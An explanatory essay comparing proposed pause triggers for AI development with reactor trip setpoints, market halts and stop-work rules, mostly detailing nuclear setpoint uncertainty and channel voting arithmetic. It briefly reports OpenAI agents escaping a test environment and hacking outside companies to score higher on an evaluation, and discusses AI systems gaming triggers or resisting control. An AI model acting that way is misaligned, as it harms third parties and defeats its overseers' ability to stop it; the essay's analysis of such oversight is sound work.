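# Reactor trips, trading halts and stop-work rules as models for pausing AI development

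## What a stop trigger must specify, and why AI developers want one

A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, under which someone must stop or slow the development of artificial intelligence. Interest in such triggers grew during 2026, as AI companies reported that their own systems were doing a growing share of the work of building the next ones. The practical question is what observation should require developers to stop if AI research begins to speed itself up, and who should choose it beforehand.

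Other fields have had to answer versions of that question. A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument reading passes a set value. Engineers call this a trip, or scram. Stock exchanges halt trading after prices fall by a set amount. Health agencies raise an alert level as cases mount, and a worker on a drilling rig is allowed to stop a job that looks unsafe. People who write about AI safety now cite several of these arrangements as models.

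### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same, but writers use the term loosely. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses it to mean that a system can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that it had not reached that point. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applied the term to something already under way. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building AI. This matters to anyone drafting a trigger, because two careful people could disagree by months or years about when recursive self-improvement began.

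Anthropic's own figures give some idea of how much AI was helping to build AI by the spring of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic expects this overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. With each release, the company also asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

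The models were weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various models to propose a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's in 64% of them. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark nonetheless put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

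An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that recursive self-improvement could produce. Suppose, for illustration, that people need twelve months to build one generation of models, and that each generation then builds its successor in half the time it took to build itself. The intervals are twelve months, six, three, one and a half, and so on, and their total never reaches twenty-four months, however many generations follow. A committee that needs two months to reach a decision has plenty of time in the first interval, but by the fourth, the model under discussion would have a successor before the committee voted.

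Something usually slows or stops a series like that. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI cut nine-tenths of the work to no time while people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the twelve months could shrink only to about five weeks. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the supply of chips and electricity may become another. Whether there will be an explosion therefore depends on how many bottlenecks AI can remove, and people drafting a trigger have to do so without knowing how many it will remove.

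### Why developers want the rule before they need it

Anthropic accepts that a single AI company worried about its pace could stop at once, but thinks a lone pause would mostly change which company leads. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* refers to this predicament, in which everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks losing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development.

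Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. Anthropic says such an agreement must also specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." On the question of who adjudicates, OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not private companies acting alone (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one was needed, Gizmodo reported.

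OpenAI halted training of its newest models more than once in 2026 after its agents behaved in unintended ways. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed common limits on development based partly on how well a model predicts text, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Some critics think it is a mistake to wait for a trigger before pausing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can build it safely. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies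 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is close but not where the edge is, and who would still be unsafe after slowing from 90 km/h to 50.

Häggström used this image to criticize Amodei's plan to go slower, but the criticism applies at least as strongly to triggers. A trigger helps only if the people setting it know roughly where the danger begins and can leave a margin before that point. In a trigger's favour, people who disagree about today's danger may still agree on what would change their minds. A developer who would never agree to stop now might agree to stop on seeing a particular thing, and might do so more readily before anyone knows which company will see it first.

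### Six questions

Whoever writes a trigger has to settle the same six questions, for a reactor as much as for a training run.

- What do people measure? It may be a pressure, a share index, a count of hospital admissions or a model's score on a test. The quantity is nearly always a stand-in for the danger, and some stand-ins are poor. Anthropic's lines of code would be one: the number could soar without research going any faster.
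- Where does the line lie? It has to sit far enough short of the danger to allow for errors in the instrument and for the time that stopping takes.
- How do they handle false alarms?
- How could someone game the trigger or disable it? In most industries the suspects are operators and managers under pressure to keep going. With AI, the model under test belongs on the list too. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies were trying, Axios reports, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.
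- Who acts, and how fast?
- What permits a restart? Sometimes a clock is enough. In other cases somebody has to show that the fault is gone, which raises the further matter of who has to be convinced.

### Spurious and missed trips

A spurious trip stops a process that did not need stopping, and a missed trip is a failure to stop one that did. Moving the threshold to get fewer of one produces more of the other. For example, suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 training runs for some dangerous tendency, ten of the runs are dangerous, and a run stops if its score passes the threshold.

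| | Line at 70 | Line at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs stopped | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous runs missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless runs stopped | 50 | 10 |

Suppose a spurious trip does one unit of harm and a missed trip does *C* units. The lower line does 50 + *C* units of harm in total and the higher one does 10 + 4*C*, so the lower line is better whenever *C* is greater than 40/3, or about thirteen. If a missed trip could mean a catastrophe, *C* is far above thirteen and the lower line looks clearly better.

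At the lower line the laboratory stops 59 runs, of which only nine are dangerous. Staff who have sat through fifty pointless stoppages will expect the next one to be pointless too, and somebody will suggest raising the line or switching the test off. The ratio is worse when dangerous runs are rarer. If the thousand runs include one dangerous run instead of ten, the lower line still produces about fifty false stops for a single true one. The harm from a false stop is also uncertain for an AI developer, because it depends on whether rivals keep training in the meantime. Only a test that separates dangerous runs from harmless ones more cleanly reduces both kinds of error together.

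### Automatic trips, decision rules and stops after an incident

An automatic trip acts without human approval. OpenAI has one for research models, which it trains without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Under a decision rule, the condition is fixed in advance but a person judges whether it holds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes one such judgement. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy. This meant that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An earlier assessment had concluded only that Astra might be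 that capable, so people had to gather more evidence before deciding. Meeting the threshold required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but did not require it to stop.

A stop called after an incident needs no threshold. Altman said that the July break-in, whose victims included the AI company Hugging Face, forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Such a stop can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, which an automatic trip generally cannot. But it comes only after something has gone wrong, and people may dispute its scope and length when it is called.

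Real arrangements mix the types. The Chinese portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that, under guidelines OpenAI published in September, a training job should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. A single click to acknowledge the alert may be enough to keep the job running. 日本時事新聞 adds that the company can also cut off the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order to do so. That figure excludes the time a person takes to notice the trouble and decide, which is probably much longer.

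### Reactors and exchanges in writing about AI

The idea of a preset line for AI predates the scares of 2026. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) discussed "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. He called capability X a tripwire. By his criteria, a good tripwire is part of a plausible account of how harm could occur, might be crossed fairly soon, and requires protections that are hard to put in place. There must also be a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. One of his six candidates was the ability to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

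Karnofsky also noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but the developer would have no practical way to show this and should arguably act as if the model had it. This method gives a reason for each threshold, but it sets the threshold at the limit of practical testing, which may not be where the danger starts. Karnofsky also set aside the question of enforcement.

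*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is a framework for responding once AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For accidental cases, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that are set up beforehand and quick to reset, and compares them directly to market halts and reactor scrams. Gruetzemacher would not rely on them against a system that is deliberately resisting, because an intelligent adversary adapts to countermeasures. For that case he recommends escalating steps that people authorise one at a time and keep up until they have verified that the threat is gone. This distinction limits the reactor comparison, since a reactor does not adapt to its operators. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection out of scope, so he does not specify what the circuit breakers should measure or what level should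 trip them.

Other writers borrowed documentation practices from dangerous industries. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, drew on liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that such proposals explicitly rely on the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

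*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. This gap in rigor also affects stop triggers. Reactor engineers analyze possible accidents to work out what instrument reading should set off a trip, and a developer without a comparable analysis has to choose the threshold some other way.

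## How reactor trip setpoints are calculated

A reactor's trip setpoint is based on an accident analysis, which AI developers lack. Engineers start with the damage they want to prevent and work back to the instrument reading that should trip the reactor, leaving a margin at each step for problems such as a slow relay or a sensor that reads low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes an acceptable method in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, now in its fourth revision (2021). A plant's owner may use another method but has to justify it.

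### From the safety limit to the analytical limit

The calculation starts with safety limits, which are limits on important process variables that protect the barriers holding in radioactive material, chiefly the metal cladding around the fuel and the steel vessel and pipes that contain the coolant. These limits come from the plant's safety analysis, and the owner must include them in the technical specifications, the part of the licence that contains binding operating limits. Where a trip protects a safety limit, the NRC requires it to be set so that automatic action "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded."

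Often no instrument can measure the quantity that matters, such as fuel temperature in today's pressurised-water reactors. Safety analysts therefore simulate accidents, assuming in each simulation that protective action starts when something measurable, such as coolant pressure or neutron flux, reaches a chosen value. This value, called the analytical limit, is acceptable if the simulated plant stays within its safety limits.

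The real plant might also survive a slightly later trip, since the simulations contain some spare margin. In draft papers from about 2015, which the NRC later released as *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, NRC engineer Paul Rebstock argued against relying on this margin. He wrote that nobody has worked out how large it is, and that a plant outside the range the analysts studied may not respond in proportion. The papers are his opinion and not NRC policy.

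The analysts also allow for the time between the reading reaching the analytical limit and the control rods starting to fall. In the simulation, this is a fixed delay during which the electronics respond and the breakers open to release the rods. For the high neutron flux trip of a Westinghouse reactor, analysts typically assume a delay of about half a second, and the rods take another two or three seconds to fall. If power were rising by 10 percentage points a second, it would go from 118% to 123% of full power before the rods moved, and it would keep rising until they were far enough in to reduce it.

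The simulation runs through that peak, and the analysts compare the worst conditions it produces with the safety limits. The analytical limit therefore already accounts for the delay, and a plant with slower breakers would need a lower analytical limit. The analysts generally cannot just subtract the analytical limit from the safety limit because the two usually apply to different quantities, as an anonymous commenter pointed out in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021).

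### Adding up the errors

A plant cannot simply set its trip at the analytical limit, because nobody knows exactly where a channel (a sensor and the electronics behind it) will trip. In a draft revision of the guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), the staff separated the setpoint, which a technician can measure during a test, from the "trippoint", the true value of the pressure or flux at the moment the channel acts. The trippoint equals the measured setpoint plus an unknown error. Engineers estimate how large that error could be, call the result the total channel uncertainty, and keep the setpoint at least that far from the analytical limit. For a quantity that is dangerous when high,

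limiting setpoint = analytical limit − total channel uncertainty.

The plant owner's instrument engineers calculate the limiting setpoint, which is the highest value at which technicians may leave the channel set. Once the NRC has approved their method as part of a setpoint control programme, the engineers can change individual setpoints without applying for a licence amendment.

Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010), a utility's technical report on three of its nuclear plants, gives a full formula for the uncertainty. Shortened, it is

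total uncertainty = SE + √(EA² + PMA² + (SCA + SMTE)² + SD² + RD² + …).

SE is systematic error, or bias, which always shifts the reading in the same direction. One cause is heating of the water column that a level gauge uses as its reference. EA allows for the heat, steam and radiation that a sensor may be exposed to during an accident. PMA covers effects in the process itself, such as hot and cold layers in a pipe that distort a thermometer's reading. SCA is the accuracy to which technicians can calibrate the sensor, and SMTE is the accuracy of the test equipment they use. SD is the drift of the sensor, and RD is the drift of the electronics racks. The full version has further terms for room temperature, power supply and parallax, the error from reading a dial at an angle.

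Engineers combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They use this method, which gives a smaller total than simple addition, because independent errors rarely all reach their worst at once in the same direction. They add errors that influence each other before squaring. For example, Dominion adds the sensor calibration error (SCA) to the test equipment error (SMTE) because the calibration can be no better than the test equipment. A bias stays outside the square root and counts in full.

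Each random term also has to be large enough, and the usual standard is 95/95, meaning at least 95% confidence that the term covers at least 95% of all errors of that kind. If engineers knew the true spread of a normally distributed error, a band of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average would cover 95% of cases. With only ten measurements, they might have underestimated the spread, so they need a band of about 3.4 standard deviations to be 95% confident of covering 95% of cases. With a hundred measurements, about 2.2 is enough.

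Several companies told the NRC that they could not get data good enough to meet the 95/95 criterion. Some said that the multipliers for small samples could use up the plant's whole operating margin, causing needless trips or preventing normal operation. Rebstock agreed that the data would often be hard to obtain and treated 95/95 as a goal, not an absolute condition. The 2018 industry standard, which the NRC now endorses, lets engineers who lack data use a bounding estimate if they document its basis. They then treat that estimate as though it met 95/95, so some of the precision in the final number may rest on judgement.

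### A high neutron flux trip

Neutron flux closely tracks the rate of fission, and so power. Westinghouse reactors commonly trip when the flux reading reaches 109% of full power, against an analytical limit of 118%. To illustrate how the nine-point gap might arise, suppose a channel has three random errors of 5, 4 and 2 points and a bias of 1 point that makes it trip late (all four figures are invented). The combined random error is the square root of 25 + 16 + 4, or 6.7 points. Adding the bias gives 7.7, so the limiting setpoint is 118 − 7.7, or 110.3%.

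Much depends on whether the errors really are independent.

| Assumption about the random errors | Total uncertainty, with bias | Limiting setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 7.7 points | 110.3% |
| The 5 and the 4 rise and fall together | 10.2 points | 107.8% |
| All three reach their worst together | 12.0 points | 106.0% |

If heat in one room affected both of the larger error terms, a setting of 109% would be too high, but no one could tell this from the individual error figures because they would be unchanged.

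The plant's target is the nominal setpoint, which the owner places at or below the limiting setpoint. Here it is 109%, which is 1.3 points lower than required. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this extra margin reduces the chance that the channel trips beyond the analytical limit from 2.5% to about 1%. A reactor has several redundant channels, so one late channel need not delay the trip. Lowering the setpoint further would bring it closer to normal power, which is 100%, so ordinary fluctuations would shut the plant down more often.

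Smaller measurement errors can earn a plant more money by allowing it to run at higher power. A commenter on the guide listed more than two dozen plants that had received approval to raise their maximum power, mostly by 1.3% to 1.7%, after installing a more accurate flow meter for measuring reactor power. The NRC does not always approve requests based on better instruments. In 2006 the LaSalle plant in Illinois asked to raise the limit on its cooling-water temperature from 100°F to 101.5°F because it planned to install better thermometers. The NRC refused because it found that the owner had not shown the thermometers were accurate enough.

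### Checking whether a setting has moved

Technicians periodically test each channel by feeding in a signal and recording the value at which it trips. They adjust the setpoint if necessary and record the value at which they leave it. The owner's engineers calculate three further limits that apply to these readings.

The as-left tolerance is a narrow band around the nominal setpoint. Technicians cannot set a channel to exactly 109%, so the setting must fall within this band before the channel goes back into service.

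The as-found tolerance is the most that engineers expect the setpoint to have moved since the last test. If the setpoint has moved further, the channel may be faulty, or the calculation behind the setpoint may be wrong. The tolerance applies in both directions, because a large drift towards tripping early is also unexpected. In the 2014 draft, the NRC staff recommended a band wide enough to cover 95% of normal movements. About one healthy channel in twenty would then fall outside it at each test. A narrower band would catch more real faults, but technicians would also have to investigate more healthy channels.

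The allowable value is an older limit on how far the setpoint may have moved in the dangerous direction. At Dominion's North Anna plant in Virginia, staff who find a setpoint beyond it must declare the channel inoperable and take corrective action. To calculate it, Dominion's engineers start at the analytical limit and subtract every error that the test cannot reveal. In the invented example, suppose the test exercises only the electronics, which account for the 2-point error. The hidden errors are then the 5-point error, the 4-point error and the bias. Their combined value is 7.4 points, so the allowable value is 110.6%.

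A common older practice calculated the allowable value by adding the errors of the electronics to the setpoint, which here would give 110.3 + 2, or 112.3%. A channel found at 112% would pass its test with only 6 points left before the analytical limit, although the hidden errors could total 7.4 points. In 2003 the NRC staff objected that one of the three methods the industry used for allowable values could reduce or eliminate the margin in this way. Since 2006 the agency has preferred to use the as-found tolerance to judge whether a channel works.

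Drift has to enter these calculations twice, and engineers should estimate it on the high side for the margin below the analytical limit and on the low side for the as-found tolerance. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2020), the draft of the current guide, explains that overestimating drift in the as-found tolerance would let a deteriorating instrument pass. Suppose a manufacturer promises drift of no more than 0.25% of the instrument's range in six months, and the plant calibrates every 24 months. The instrument could move by 1% if it keeps drifting one way. If each six months' drift is independent of the last, the square-root rule gives 0.5%. A cautious engineer might use 1% for the margin and 0.5% for the as-found tolerance.

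### Drifting instruments and Regulatory Guide 1.105

The method was developed because instrument setpoints drifted. Between January 1972 and June 1973, the abnormal occurrence that American plants reported most often was a protective instrument's setpoint moving outside its licensed limits. The Instrument Society of America (ISA), now the International Society of Automation, formed a subcommittee on the problem in April 1975. The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.105 that November and revised it a year later, according to a history in the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (1996). The ISA published its own standard, 67.04, in 1982. When the NRC endorsed that standard in 1986, plants were still reporting large numbers of setpoints outside their limits.

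By the 1990s, many reactor owners wanted to calibrate their instruments every twenty-four months to match a longer fuel cycle, and had to show that the instruments would hold steady for that long. NRC reviewers found that some owners had discarded valid readings as outliers, used data from too few instruments, or assumed without good reason that drift did not grow with time. The first and third errors make an instrument look steadier than it is, which would help owners justify the longer interval.

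Old settings could also stay in use for decades. The original licence limits at Surry, a Dominion plant licensed before 1974, did not allow for the instrument errors that show up in channel tests. In 2008 Dominion revised 16 limits for the reactor trip system and 11 for the emergency safety equipment, and changed four of the setpoints. Digital equipment removes one source of drift, because a number stored in software does not change over time, but the sensor connected to it can still drift.

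The fourth revision of the guide took years of argument. Rebstock was the principal author of the 2014 draft, which drew more than 600 comments from eleven groups and individuals. One dispute was over whether the 95% criterion should cover errors in both directions or only the dangerous one. A band that covers 95% of errors leaves 2.5% outside it on each side, and for a high-flux trip only one side is dangerous, so a margin of half the band's width gives a 97.5% chance that the channel trips in time. GE Hitachi, a reactor manufacturer, objected that the NRC had always required 95%, and that the extra margin would add little safety while noticeably increasing the chance of needless trips. Rebstock replied that instrument errors are equally likely to be high or low, so the two-sided band was right.

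He was right about the errors, but the regulator must still decide how much risk of a late trip is acceptable. In the invented example, accepting a 95% chance of tripping in time would raise the limiting setpoint from 110.3% to 111.4%.

The NRC never finished that draft. Instead, the ISA rewrote its standard through a committee that included GE Hitachi and Westinghouse representatives and had the NRC as a voting member. The NRC then proposed to endorse the 2018 standard without exceptions. Rebstock filed a formal dissent on two points, and a member of the public who read it understood him to want a stricter requirement than 95/95. The agency considered the dissent under its standing procedure and changed nothing, reasoning that 95/95 on each channel, with redundant channels, gave reasonable assurance of protection. It issued the revision in February 2021.

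Another commenter complained that the public had thirty days to respond instead of the usual sixty, and that there had been no public meeting since 2014. Someone else recalled a 2019 advisory meeting at which the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body that has studied drift for years, said that non-disclosure agreements prevented it from sharing its raw data with the NRC. The NRC therefore lacked access to some of the best evidence on drift, even after more than four decades of guidance on the subject.

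### Trips that act on the rate of growth

Each fission in a reactor releases two or three neutrons, and power stays level if on average exactly one of them causes another fission. If the average rises to 1.001, each generation of fissions is 0.1% larger than the one before. Most neutrons emerge at the instant of fission, and any fission they cause follows within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons emerged that quickly, there would be 10,000 generations in a second and power would rise about 20,000-fold, too fast for falling control rods to stop.

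Reactors are controllable because a small share of their neutrons are delayed. In uranium-235 fission, about 0.65% of the neutrons come from the radioactive decay of fission fragments, on average about thirteen seconds after the fission. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone don't quite replace each generation, so growth depends on the delayed ones. Power first jumps by a little under a fifth, then grows by about 2% a second. Engineers describe this rate by the reactor period, the time in which power multiplies by *e*, or about 2.7. Here the period is about 55 seconds, which corresponds to a doubling time of 38 seconds. A half-second delay in the trip matters little at that rate.

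A trip on power level gives late warning of this kind of growth. If power doubles steadily, a reactor that will trip at 109% is at only 54.5% one doubling earlier, and during start-up it may be at a tiny fraction of one percent. Power plants partly address this with separate start-up trips at much lower flux levels. Many research reactors also trip when the period becomes too short, whatever the power.

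Some power reactors trip when the flux changes too fast. Dominion's Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin had one trip for a rapid rise and another for a rapid fall, which can mean that a control rod has accidentally dropped into the core. The circuit measures roughly how much the flux has changed in the last few moments, and a time constant determines how quickly older readings lose their effect. With a setpoint of 5 points and a time constant of 2 seconds, for example, it would trip on a sudden jump of 5 points or on any sustained climb faster than 2.5 points a second.

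If power were growing with a period of 10 seconds, this rate trip would act at 30% of full power, about 13 seconds before the level trip at 109%. This estimate ignores all other trips and the tendency of the reactor's power growth to slow as it heats. With the 55-second period, the level trip would act first, because power would still be rising too slowly to trigger the rate trip when it reached 109%. A rate signal also magnifies noise. Engineers can smooth the signal with a longer time constant, but the circuit then takes longer to respond to a change in the rate.

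Neither kind of trip can do much once the excess goes beyond 0.65%. At a multiplication factor of 1.0075, prompt neutrons alone can sustain a growing chain reaction, and the period shrinks to about a tenth of a second, while the rods take two or three seconds to fall. Designers therefore limit how much reactivity the loss of any one control rod can add. They also rely on the uranium-238 in the fuel, which captures more neutrons as it heats up and so limits the rise before the rods arrive.

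## Spurious reactor trips and voting between redundant channels

Moving a setpoint further from normal operation prevents some needless shutdowns but leaves less margin before the safety limit. Reactor designers can also install several channels and have the reactor trip only when a set number of them agree, which is called voting logic. They try to avoid spurious trips because these are a safety problem as well as an expense.

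### What a needless trip costs

When a reactor trips unnecessarily, its owner first loses the electricity it would have generated. Over the last five years, American reactors have taken an average of about 11 days to return to 95% power after a scram, according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's log of events reported to the NRC. That average includes trips that followed real breakdowns, and reactors probably recover faster from purely spurious ones. NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap* lists 38 forced outages that season, 22 of them scrams, with 171 reactor-days offline, or about four and a half days per outage. A 1,000-megawatt reactor offline for that long loses 108,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth more than $4 million at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour.

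A trip also strains thick steel parts, because fission power falls within seconds, the coolant temperature changes, and the surface of the steel changes temperature faster than the inside. Each trip uses up a little of the steel's fatigue life. Designers of Westinghouse plants typically allowed for 400 trips from full power in forty years, so a plant that tripped ten times a year would have used up the allowance by the end of its original licence.

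Spurious trips can make a plant less safe because the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. Right after a trip, radioactive decay heats the fuel at about 6% of full power. Pumps and valves must remove that heat while the plant, whose own generator has stopped, draws electricity from the grid, and sometimes one of them fails. In a letter to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-assessment body, the NRC (1989) reported 43 cases since January 1984 in which a false signal from the protection system shut down a reactor and equipment failures or staff errors then complicated the recovery. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, therefore include spurious trips among initiating events, the unplanned events that risk analysts use as starting points when they work out how an accident might unfold.

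The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) allows a rough estimate of this risk. In the agency's risk studies, about six scrams per year of operation would raise the annual chance of core damage by one in 100,000, and about 25 would raise it by one in 10,000. Each additional scram a year therefore adds roughly two to four chances in a million. A false trip at a healthy plant probably adds less risk, since the studies cover scrams of all kinds.

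Suppose a missed trip led to core damage one time in a hundred. It would then be about 3,000 times as dangerous as a scram, so a designer who accepted 5,000 needless scrams to prevent one missed trip would make the plant less safe.

### The arithmetic of voting

Let *p* be the chance that a channel fails to signal when it should, and *q* the chance that it signals falsely during some short period. Assume for now that channels fail independently. A system with one channel, called one-out-of-one, misses a needed trip with probability *p* and trips falsely with probability *q*.

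In a one-out-of-two system, either of two channels can trip the reactor. A necessary trip is missed only if both channels fail, which has probability *p*². But a false signal from either one shuts the plant down, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *q*)², or nearly 2*q* when *q* is small.

In two-out-of-three logic, the reactor misses a needed trip if at least two channels fail to signal. If each channel fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of a missed trip is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where the 3 counts the possible pairs of failed channels. A spurious trip requires at least two channels to signal falsely, so the same formula applies with *q*, the probability that a channel signals falsely, in place of *p*.

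Two-out-of-four logic can still trip the reactor when two channels have failed, so a missed trip requires at least three failures. If each channel fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of a missed trip is 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴. A spurious trip requires false signals from at least two channels. If each channel gives a false signal independently with probability *q*, the probability of a spurious trip is 6*q*²(1 − *q*)² + 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴, where the 6 is the number of possible pairs of channels.

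With a 1% chance of each error per channel, the results per million are:

| Voting logic | Missed trips | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One-out-of-two | 100 | 19,900 |
| Two-out-of-three | 298 | 298 |
| Two-out-of-four | 4 | 592 |

Two-out-of-three voting makes missed trips and spurious trips each about 34 times rarer than with a single channel. A fourth channel cuts missed trips by a further factor of 75 but doubles spurious trips.

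### Faults that channels share

The estimate of four missed trips in a million is too low, because channels do not fail independently. A technician may calibrate all four with the same faulty gauge. All four sensors may have come from one defective batch, or their cables may all run through a room that catches fire. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

Suppose that 5% of channel failures are of this kind and disable every channel at once. The chance of a shared failure is then 5% of 1%, or 500 in a million. Independent failures of the four channels add only about three in a million. Installing eight or even twenty channels would not reduce the chance of a shared failure.

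Shared failures also nearly eliminate the advantage of four channels over two. With these failures included, one-out-of-two logic misses about 590 trips in a million and two-out-of-four logic misses about 503. The two extra channels are still worth having, mostly because they prevent spurious trips. The 5% is a round number for illustration. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* provides the NRC's risk models with common-cause estimates based on operating experience, which the laboratory updates every four or five years.

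Adding channels that measure a different quantity does more good than adding copies of the same channel. If a pressurised-water reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators, the water level in them falls and the pressure of the reactor coolant rises. A plant can have four channels measuring the level and four measuring the pressure, and trip the reactor if either set signals a trip. The level channels can then still trip the reactor if a bad batch of sensors disables the pressure channels.

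If the two sets fail independently, the chance that both miss is the square of 503 in a million, or about one in four million. That is probably too optimistic again, but even if one in twenty of the shared failures in one set also disabled the other, the reactor would miss about 25 trips in a million, compared with 500 for eight pressure channels.

Using different measurements also gives some protection against mistakes in the accident analysis, for instance if pressure rises more slowly than the analysts expected. But spurious trips roughly double, because either set can cause one. Both sets also still act through the same breakers and control rods, so a common fault there would disable both.

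### Testing a channel while the reactor runs

Operators see a false signal as soon as it appears. A channel that can no longer signal looks healthy until someone tests it or it is needed, so *p* depends on how often technicians test. If a channel develops a hidden fault once in 12.5 years on average and technicians test it every three months, a fault goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average and the channel is dead 1% of the time. With a yearly test, the channel would be dead 4% of the time, and the independent part of the missed-trip chance under two-out-of-four logic would rise about sixtyfold, to 250 in a million.

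Testing a channel takes it out of service. Technicians can bypass the channel, so that the logic ignores it and needs votes from two of the remaining three to trip the reactor. Or they can put it in the tripped state, where it counts as one vote and any one of the other three completes the trip. With the channel in the tripped state, the chance of a missed trip is only one in a million, but the chance of a spurious one is about 3% while the test lasts.

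Technicians at a plant with only three channels have a harder choice. If they bypass one, both of the others must work, and the chance of a missed trip rises to about 2%. If they trip it instead, the chance of a spurious trip rises to about 2%. This tradeoff is a strong argument for a fourth channel.

Suppose each of four channels spends four hours a month in bypass, one at a time. Missed trips from independent failures then rise from 4 in a million to a monthly average of about 10 in a million, still far below the 500 in a million from shared failures. So who does the testing matters more than how long it takes. If different technicians test the channels on different days, one person's mistake is less likely to affect all four.

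### The American record since 1984

In 1984 and 1985, each American reactor averaged 4.4 unplanned automatic scrams a year, according to INPO figures quoted by the NRC. The protection system caused 22% of them, or nearly one per reactor per year. The NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002) records 92 scrams nationwide in 2000, or about 0.9 per reactor. The rate of automatic scrams fell even further than this, because the 2000 figure also includes manual scrams.

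Scrams became rarer largely because fewer problems in the plant called for one, and better voting could not have achieved most of the reduction. Even if protection systems had never tripped falsely, reactors in the mid-1980s would still have averaged 3.4 automatic scrams a year, all set off by something else in the plant. One target of the reduction programmes was the feedwater system, which supplies the steam generators. Utilities with similar reactors worked together to improve it.

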